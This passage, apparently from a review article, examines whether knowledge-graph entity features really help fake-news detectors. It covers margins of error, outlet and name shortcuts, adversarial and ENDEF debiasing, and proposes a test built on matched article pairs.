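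| Detector and test set | Test items | Accuracy | Margin, in points | Reported gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompareNet, SLN | 360 | 89.2% | ±3.2 | 2.8 over the best baseline in its paper |
| CompareNet, LUN-test | 3,000 | 69.1% | ±1.7 | 1.6 from comparing entities |
| DEAP-FAKED, CoAID | about 126 | 78% | ±7.2 | 2 from graph vectors |
| DEAP-FAKED, Kaggle titles | about 2,800 | 90% | ±1.1 | 9 from graph vectors |
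| KITE, PolitiFact | 65 | 86.8% | ±8.2 | 0.9 over KAN |
| KnowBert, LIAR | about 1,270 | 29.0% | ±2.5 | 2.6 over BERT |
| KGAlign without pictures, Fakeddit | 3,976 | 84.1% | ±1.1 | 0.9 from the graph |

Only the gain that Mayank and colleagues report on the Kaggle titles is much larger than its margin of error. It is almost certainly not due to chance, but its cause is unknown because there was no control using random entity vectors.

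These margins apply to single scores. The margin for the difference between two models tested on separate samples would be about 1.4 times as large, or 2.4 points on LUN-test. It can be smaller when both models are tested on the same articles, because articles that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference.

Let b be the number of articles that only the first model labels correctly, and c the number that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its margin is approximately

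margin = 1.96 √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

CompareNet labels about 48 more LUN-test articles correctly with entity comparison than without it. The table shows how the margin would depend on the number of articles that only one of the two versions labels correctly.

| Articles where one version is correct | Correct only with comparison | Correct only without it | Gain and margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
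| 100 | 74 | 26 | 1.6 ± 0.7 |
| 400 | 224 | 176 | 1.6 ± 1.3 |
| 900 | 474 | 426 | 1.6 ± 2.0 |

The gain is larger than its margin in the first two cases but not in the last. Hu and colleagues report average scores, which do not show how many such articles there are.

McNemar's test uses the same idea. If two models are equally good, each article that only one of them gets right is like a coin toss. Verma used the test on two linear classifiers that scored 99.12% and 99.09% on 7,766 articles. Only one classifier was right on 19 of those articles, the higher-scoring one on 11 and the other on 8. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 65% of the time, so the higher score is no reason to prefer that classifier.

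Under this test, a net gain of fewer than six articles on a single run cannot be significant at the usual 5% level. If a graph corrects five labels and introduces no errors, the chance of a split that one-sided in either direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%. For six labels, it is 3.1%. KITE's lead over KAN is less than one article, and DEAP-FAKED's gain in accuracy on CoAID is about three.

Averaging several training runs reduces the variation from random starting weights, but not the uncertainty from testing on a single set of articles. The formulas also treat articles as independent, but LUN-test's 3,000 articles come from only six outlets, and articles from the same outlet resemble each other. The uncertainty about how CompareNet would perform on a new outlet is therefore larger than 1.7 points.

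## Do entity features detect falsehood, or recognise names and outlets?

Even a statistically significant gain in performance can have nothing to do with whether articles are true. A classifier is trained to predict labels, so it can use anything correlated with them, such as the outlet, the people in the story, its subject or the presence of a web link. These shortcuts work on test articles that resemble the training articles but can fail on others.

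### Recognising the outlet

In LUN's training set, all the satire comes from The Onion, all the hoaxes from American News and all the propaganda from Activist Report, so telling these three classes apart is the same as telling three websites apart. Vaibhav and colleagues validated their models on held-out articles from these outlets and tested them on articles from new ones. The table gives F1 in per cent and includes the word-frequency classifier from Rashkin and colleagues for comparison.

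| Model | Familiar outlets | New outlets | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 91.0 | 65.0 | 26.0 |
| LSTM | 88.8 | 55.1 | 33.7 |
| CNN | 96.5 | 54.0 | 42.4 |
| BERT vectors + LSTM | 95.1 | 54.9 | 40.2 |
| GCN | 96.8 | 65.0 | 31.8 |
| GCN + attention | 97.6 | 67.1 | 30.5 |
| GAT, two heads | 97.8 | 67.0 | 30.9 |

Scores on familiar outlets are a poor guide to scores on new ones. The CNN is only 1.3 points behind the GAT on familiar outlets but 13 points behind on new ones. A program that only recognised outlets would get everything right on familiar outlets and about 25% right on new ones. All the models score above 25% on new outlets, so they learned something that carries over. Part of the drop may also come from the labels, since American News and DC Gazette both count as hoax sites but their articles may be false in different ways.

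Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, measured the same effect on NELA, a much larger collection. Each NELA article inherits its outlet's rating from the volunteer-run website Media Bias/Fact Check. Given the title and article, RoBERTa was 96.9% accurate with a random split, but 80.4% accurate when the validation articles came from outlets absent from training. With titles alone, its accuracy fell from 85.2% to 70.4%. Accuracy on unseen outlets also depended heavily on which outlets were chosen. The 80.4% had a standard deviation of 11.9 points over five runs, so a single choice of test outlets, as in LUN, can be misleading.

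When labels follow the outlet, an accurate article can be labelled unreliable. One NELA article, from the Daily Mail, accurately reported that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. It resembled the BBC's coverage that day, but it is labelled "unreliable" because of the Daily Mail's rating. A detector that checked the article's facts against a perfect knowledge graph would classify it as reliable and be marked wrong.

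Outlets are harder to memorise when a dataset contains more of them. For *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) assembled 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers and masked the publishers' references to themselves. They trained a classifier on top of DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, and left most of its weights unchanged. Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

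| What is new in the test articles | Score on familiar articles | Score on new articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| COVID-19 as a subject | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topic | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publisher | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Year | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The many new terms in COVID-19 news did not reduce the classifier's performance when the articles came from publishers in its training data. Performance dropped most when the classifier was trained on left-leaning and centrist publishers and tested on right-leaning ones, probably because it had learned to treat some signs of political allegiance as signs of reliability. These experiments used only text, so they don't show whether a knowledge graph would have reduced the drops.

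### Training a network to ignore the outlet

One remedy is to penalise a network for learning features that identify the publisher. McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, tried this on about 330,000 German articles from four regular news sites and 11 satirical ones. An LSTM with attention turns each article into features. One output layer uses these to predict whether the article is satire, and another uses them to name the publisher. The second layer learns to name the publisher as well as it can, while the features change to make this harder:

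θ := θ − η ( ∂J_satire/∂θ − λ ∂J_publisher/∂θ )

Here θ stands for the weights that produce the features, J_satire and J_publisher are the two losses, η is the learning rate, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minus sign before λ reverses the usual update for the publisher task.

For example, one article begins with "dpo", which parodies the German news agency dpa and appears only on the satirical site Der Postillon. The numbers below are invented. Each pull is how strongly one task would increase the weight on a feature, and the net change is the satire pull minus λ times the publisher pull.

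| Feature | Satire pull | Publisher pull | Net change, λ = 0.2 | Net change, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dpo" | 0.3 | 2.0 | −0.10 | −1.10 |
| Mock-serious tone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Absurd proposal | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

With λ at 0.2, the network loses "dpo" and keeps the other two. A larger λ also removes the tone, which is a real sign of satire but also differs between sites. The test results follow this pattern.

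| Training | Satire F1 | Publisher precision | Publisher F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 66.5 | 44.2 | 49.3 |
| λ = 0.2 | 66.0 | 30.8 | 39.5 |
| λ = 0.7 | 56.6 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| Always the most common class | 0.0 | 29.1 | 37.8 |

With the smaller penalty, the publisher layer predicted the same newspaper, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, for 98.2% of articles, while the satire detection score fell by only half a point. In the "dpo" article, the network's attention moved from "dpo" to the words for "series of murders".

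The test articles came from the same 15 sites as the training articles, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty helps on new sites. The network may also still depend on one outlet. Der Postillon supplies 53% of the satire, and the network detected about half of the satirical articles with or without the penalty, so it could have reached these scores by recognising little besides Der Postillon's articles. *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (Stöckl, 2018) tested a German satire detector on outlets that were not in its training data, where it reached 88.2% accuracy and an F1 of 76.3%.

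### Names that change sides

Names are a more direct problem for entity features. When Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the titles in FakeNewsNet, the five words most predictive of unreliable news were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and a misspelling of "jennifer". This classifier was about 78% accurate, and a BERT model given the whole article reached only 81%. Labelling every article as real would score about 75%, because that is the share of real articles in FakeNewsNet. The researchers attribute the link between names and unreliable news to fact-checkers' choice of stories, many of which have clickbait titles about celebrities.

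Zhu, Sheng and colleagues showed in *Generalizing to the Future* (2022) that such associations can change quickly. They counted fake and real posts about particular entities in a dataset from the Chinese social network Weibo.

| Entity | Share fake, 2010–17 | Share fake, 2018 | Posts, 2010–17 | Posts, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 51% | 32% | 543 | 197 |
| Hong Kong | 73% | 27% | 212 | 59 |
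| Nanjing | 69% | 8% | 158 | 51 |
| Apple | 62% | 74% | 66 | 86 |
| Samsung | 65% | 11% | 54 | 9 |
| Donald Trump | 3% | 67% | 29 | 144 |
| Jack Ma | 57% | 30% | 28 | 10 |
| McDonald's | 54% | 100% | 24 | 53 |
| Huawei | 0% | 23% | 21 | 43 |
| Lionel Messi | 0% | 89% | 8 | 95 |

A program that gave every post the label more common for its entity in 2010–17 would be right about 61% of the time on these ten entities in that period, but only 39% in 2018, which is worse than chance. Zhu and colleagues picked the entities as typical examples, and a few repeated rumours could explain some of the changes, so the average entity may be more stable.

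### Removing the direct effect of names

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways an entity can affect the predicted label. It can act through the content of the post, since a post about Messi uses the language of football, or directly, when the name alone pushes the prediction towards "real" or "fake". Their method, ENDEF, tries to remove only the direct effect.

1. A named-entity recogniser extracts the entities from each training post.
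2. A small network receives only these entities and computes a score r_E, which is positive for "fake" and negative for "real".
3. An ordinary detector receives the whole text and computes its own score r_P.
4. Training combines the two into one probability, s(0.8 r_P + 0.2 r_E), where s converts a score to a value between 0 and 1. A second loss, with a weight of 0.2, trains the entity network to predict the label by itself.
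5. When ENDEF classifies a new post, it discards r_E and uses s(r_P).

The entity network learns some of the association between names and labels, so the detector learns less of it. Suppose a training post mentions Trump, the entity network's score is −3, and the detector's score is 0. The combined score is −0.6, which gives a 35% probability that the post is fake. The update to the detector's score is proportional to 0.8 × 0.35, or 0.28, if the post is real, and to 0.8 × 0.65, or 0.52, if it is fake. With a neutral entity network, it would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, in both cases. The detector therefore learns less from posts whose label the name already predicts, and more from the exceptions.

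The detector still receives the names in the text, so ENDEF weakens the association but may not remove it entirely. ENDEF also randomly deletes or masks words and entities during training. This could account for some of the improvement, but Zhu and colleagues do not report its effect separately.

They added ENDEF to five detectors, trained them on items up to 2017, and tested them on items from 2018. The table gives macro F1 in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

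| Detector | Weibo | Weibo, with ENDEF | GossipCop | GossipCop, with ENDEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 71.7 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| EANN | 71.6 | 73.7 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| BERT | 76.0 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| MDFEND | 70.5 | 73.1 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| BERT with emotion features | 75.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 80.1 |

ENDEF improved every detector, by an average of 1.7 points on Weibo and 0.8 on GossipCop. Zhu and colleagues think the gain was larger on Weibo because its posts are shorter, so each name makes up more of the evidence. They also tested ENDEF on ten months of data from 2021, with 774 fake items and 30,977 real ones. The relative gains in macro F1 ranged from 0.6% to 2.6%, although EANN's accuracy fell slightly.

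These gains are modest. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which performance fell by about 10% when the test items were newer than the training items. Either names cause only a small part of that loss, or ENDEF removes only a small part of their effect.

### Do entity vectors make the problem worse?

Many knowledge-based detectors add the connection between entities and labels that ENDEF tries to remove. DEAP-FAKED, for example, joins the average entity vector to the text vector just before the final network, which lets the network associate names with labels more directly. Entity linking also maps "Trump", "Donald Trump" and "the US president" to one vector. The detector can then combine examples of all three phrases, which a text classifier has to learn separately, so it may learn a misleading association from fewer articles.

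The argument for entity vectors is that they describe more than a name. Suppose Trump's vector is (2, 1) and training gives both positions a weight of −1. He then contributes −3, a strong push towards "real". A politician who never appeared in the training articles might have the vector (2, 0.5) and contribute −2.5, whereas a text classifier has nothing comparable for an unfamiliar name. This is useful if stories about politicians in general are more often real, but if the association came from a few early posts about Trump, the classifier will extend the mistake to other politicians.

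Zhu and colleagues' counts roughly show how far similar entities move together. The three Chinese cities had high shares of fake posts before 2018 and much lower ones afterwards. A classifier that had generalised from them to a fourth city would probably have been wrong about that city too. Apple and Samsung started with similar shares, 62% and 65%, and ended at 74% and 11%, though Samsung's second figure is based on only nine posts. In these cases, knowing an entity's type would not have protected a classifier from the change.

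*FineFake* also argues that graphs can connect subjects that share little vocabulary. Words such as "vaccine" and "side-effect" are common in fake health stories but rare in business news, so a classifier that relies on them has few useful cues when the subject changes. Facts about a company or a drug stay the same in both subjects, but this helps only if the detector uses those facts. If it uses an entity's vector only to recognise the name, it can carry a misleading association from one subject to the other when the entity appears in both.

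Zhu and colleagues used five detectors in their experiments, all of which work from text alone. They did not try adding ENDEF to DEAP-FAKED or KAN, which would show how much of the graph's contribution remains when names can no longer affect the label directly.

### Links, length and topics

Some shortcuts come from an item's format. Whitehouse and colleagues found links in 95.3% of the real COVID-19 posts but only 42.3% of the fake ones. Given the size of each class, labelling posts with a link as real and all others as fake would be about 77% accurate. A missing link is a stronger sign than a present one, since about 92% of the posts without a link are fake. Real posts are also longer, averaging 32 words to the fake posts' 22.

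Entity features do not avoid this problem. Because ERNIE treated "https" as an entity, the presence of a link had its own entity vector.

The number of entities can also be a shortcut, so a detector could gain accuracy from FineFake's graph by estimating how many entities an item has. Items from official outlets, which are nearly all real, average 5.6 linked entities, while items from Snopes, which are mostly fake, average 1.7. Averaging the entity vectors does not fully hide the count, because an average of many different vectors tends to be shorter than a single vector.

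Topic is a weaker cue in FineFake. The share of fake items ranges from 32% in entertainment to 47% in business, so most items in every topic are real. A classifier using only the topic could do no better than label everything real, but topic can still affect borderline cases when combined with other features.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measured how much detectors depend on such cues by reversing them between training and testing. For example, if most fake training items have a negative tone and most real ones a positive tone, the test items have the opposite pairing. The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy in per cent after training on a random sample and after training on a sample whose cue is reversed in the test items. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model.

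| Cue | PolitiFact, random | PolitiFact, reversed | GossipCop, random | GossipCop, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.0 | 85.0 | 47.6 | 57.1 |
| Style | 92.9 | 85.7 | 82.5 | 70.0 |
| Topic | 100.0 | 94.3 | 88.2 | 85.3 |
| Perplexity | 97.1 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 25.6 |

Reversing the topic lowered accuracy by only three to six points here, but on Tianchi, another of the datasets, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 35.1%. The samples are very small. The GossipCop perplexity scores are consistent with 34 and 11 correct answers out of 43, which is still a large difference, but the sentiment scores differ by only about two items.

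Wan and colleagues also had Llama 3, an open language model, rewrite the items. In one test, it made the tone formal for one class and informal for the other in the training data, then did the reverse in the test data. DeBERTa's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 80.2% to 6.7%, so far below 50% that it must have learned to predict the label from the tone. Accuracy changed only slightly when the rewriting was unrelated to the label, so machine-written text alone did not cause the drop. Llama 3, which classified the items without training on them, fell only from 58.8% to 56.4%, but it was little better than chance to begin with.

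None of the seven detectors in this study uses a knowledge graph.

### Knowledge-based detectors on new material

A few recent experiments use unfamiliar news to test detectors that draw on outside knowledge. Wei and colleagues compared several of these detectors on GossipCop and on RealTimeNews-25, their collection of recent news. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Detector | Outside knowledge | GossipCop | RealTimeNews-25 |
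|---|---|---|---|
| EANN | None | 86.4 | 49.9 |
| SAFE | None | 83.8 | 54.4 |
| MIMoE-FND | None | 89.5 | 50.1 |
| ARG | A language model's reasoning | 86.3 | 55.7 |
| HiSS | Retrieved text | 79.8 | 62.1 |
| DEFAME | Retrieved text | 82.2 | 69.8 |
| EASE | Retrieved text and a language model's reasoning | 90.4 | 75.6 |

HiSS and DEFAME score lower on GossipCop than all three detectors that use no outside knowledge, but much higher than them on the recent news. This is what one would expect if the three detectors learned shortcuts specific to GossipCop, while HiSS and DEFAME retrieved facts relevant to the new stories.

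DEFAME may be more accurate when it finds evidence than its overall result suggests. For 45.6% of the recent items it answered "not enough information", which Wei and colleagues counted as "fake". If missing evidence were unrelated to whether an item is true, about 44% of these answers would be right, matching the share of fake items in the collection. DEFAME would then have to be right on about 92% of the remaining items to reach 69.8% overall. All of this supports using retrieved text, but it is weak evidence about entity vectors.

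*Reasoning through Evolution* tests AKA-Fake, a detector that selects parts of a knowledge graph. Trained on 100 labelled articles from PolitiFact, AKA-Fake was 70.6% accurate on the rest of that dataset. When the training articles came from GossipCop instead, its accuracy fell to 68.4% and its F1 on fake articles fell from 70.0 to 63.4. On MCFEND, a Chinese collection, the same change lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 63.3%. About 74% of MCFEND's items are fake, so labelling everything fake would have been more accurate in both cases. The study did not test AKA-Fake without its graph, so the graph's effect on these drops is unknown.

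The FineFake experiments offer a closer comparison, between FineFake's own detector, KEAN, and four detectors without a graph. KEAN averages entity vectors and also uses the reversed update from McHardy and colleagues' method, so that its features reveal less about an item's topic or platform. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on social media posts.

| Test items | KEAN | Best detector without a graph |
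|---|---|---|
| Social media, entertainment | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| Social media, conflict | 71.6 | 71.4 |
| Official outlets, same topic | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| Snopes, same topic | 63.4 | 63.1 |
| Official outlets, new topic | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| Snopes, new topic | 71.0 | 70.6 |

KEAN leads in three of the six tests, by at most 0.4 points, and trails in the others by up to 2.6. These results do not support the idea that a graph helps a detector work across different kinds of news, at least when the detector only averages the graph's vectors. KEAN did better in some tests with other training platforms, which FineFake attributes to a step that adjusts for the share of fake items on each platform.

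That share can dominate the results. M3FEND, one of the detectors without a graph, was trained on stories about conflict from official outlets and then tested on political posts from social media. Its accuracy was 33.1% and its weighted F1 was 16.4, exactly what a program would score by giving every post the same label, which in this case was apparently "real".

FineFake labels some items as contradicting outside knowledge, such as a picture said to show a boy when the person is Joe Biden's granddaughter. Style alone would not expose this error. But when detectors had to choose among all six categories, M3FEND was 68.0% accurate, ahead of the knowledge-based KDCN (66.8%) and KAN (63.2%). FineFake gives only overall scores for this task, so the knowledge-based detectors may still have been better at finding contradictions. The dataset also does not control for differences in length and platform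 between real and fake items, so it does not separate knowledge from style.

### A test with matched articles

A fairer test would use pairs of articles about the same event, one true and one false, that name the same entities and have the same style and length. The event would have to be more recent than both the graph and the training data of any language model in the detector, so that neither contained the answer.

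Matching the entities in a real and a fake article prevents a detector from using names to tell them apart. If both articles mention the same minister, company and city, DEAP-FAKED could distinguish them only through the text, whereas CompareNet might do so by comparing each one with Wikipedia. The test would therefore compare fusion methods as well as detectors with and without a graph.

Matching the style is harder. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that when people create fake articles by editing real ones, a classifier can learn to recognise the editor's style. The same writer or language model should therefore write both the true and the false article, each from its own list of facts, with the lists differing in one claim.

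Existing datasets meet some of these conditions. Wan and colleagues turned questions and answers into two sets of claims, changing some of the answers, as in "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki". The claims are single sentences, and the changed answer often introduces a different entity. Wei and colleagues' collection is recent, but its fake articles have altered names and sometimes an altered style, while its real articles are the originals. Jin and colleagues grouped claims that concern the same events but have different labels, but the claims come from older datasets based on Wikipedia.

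The pairs should include two kinds of false claim. Some would contradict a fact already in the graph, for example by placing a well-known company's headquarters in the wrong country. Others would concern only the new event, such as whether a regulator approved a drug on Tuesday. A detector that uses the facts in its graph should do better than a text-only version on the first kind. An old graph has no facts that could settle the second kind, so the detector should pick out the false article only about half the time. If it did much better, the pairs would still contain a shortcut. Adding the new facts to the graph and rerunning the test would show whether updating the graph helps.

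In 2022, Whitehouse and colleagues called for a test with changing knowledge and automatically generated fake news, but none of the experiments described here used matched pairs to test an entity-graph detector. Such a test would need to be fairly large, because even with 2,400 pairs, the 95% margin of error around a score of 50% is two percentage points, about the size of many of the gains researchers have reported for graphs.
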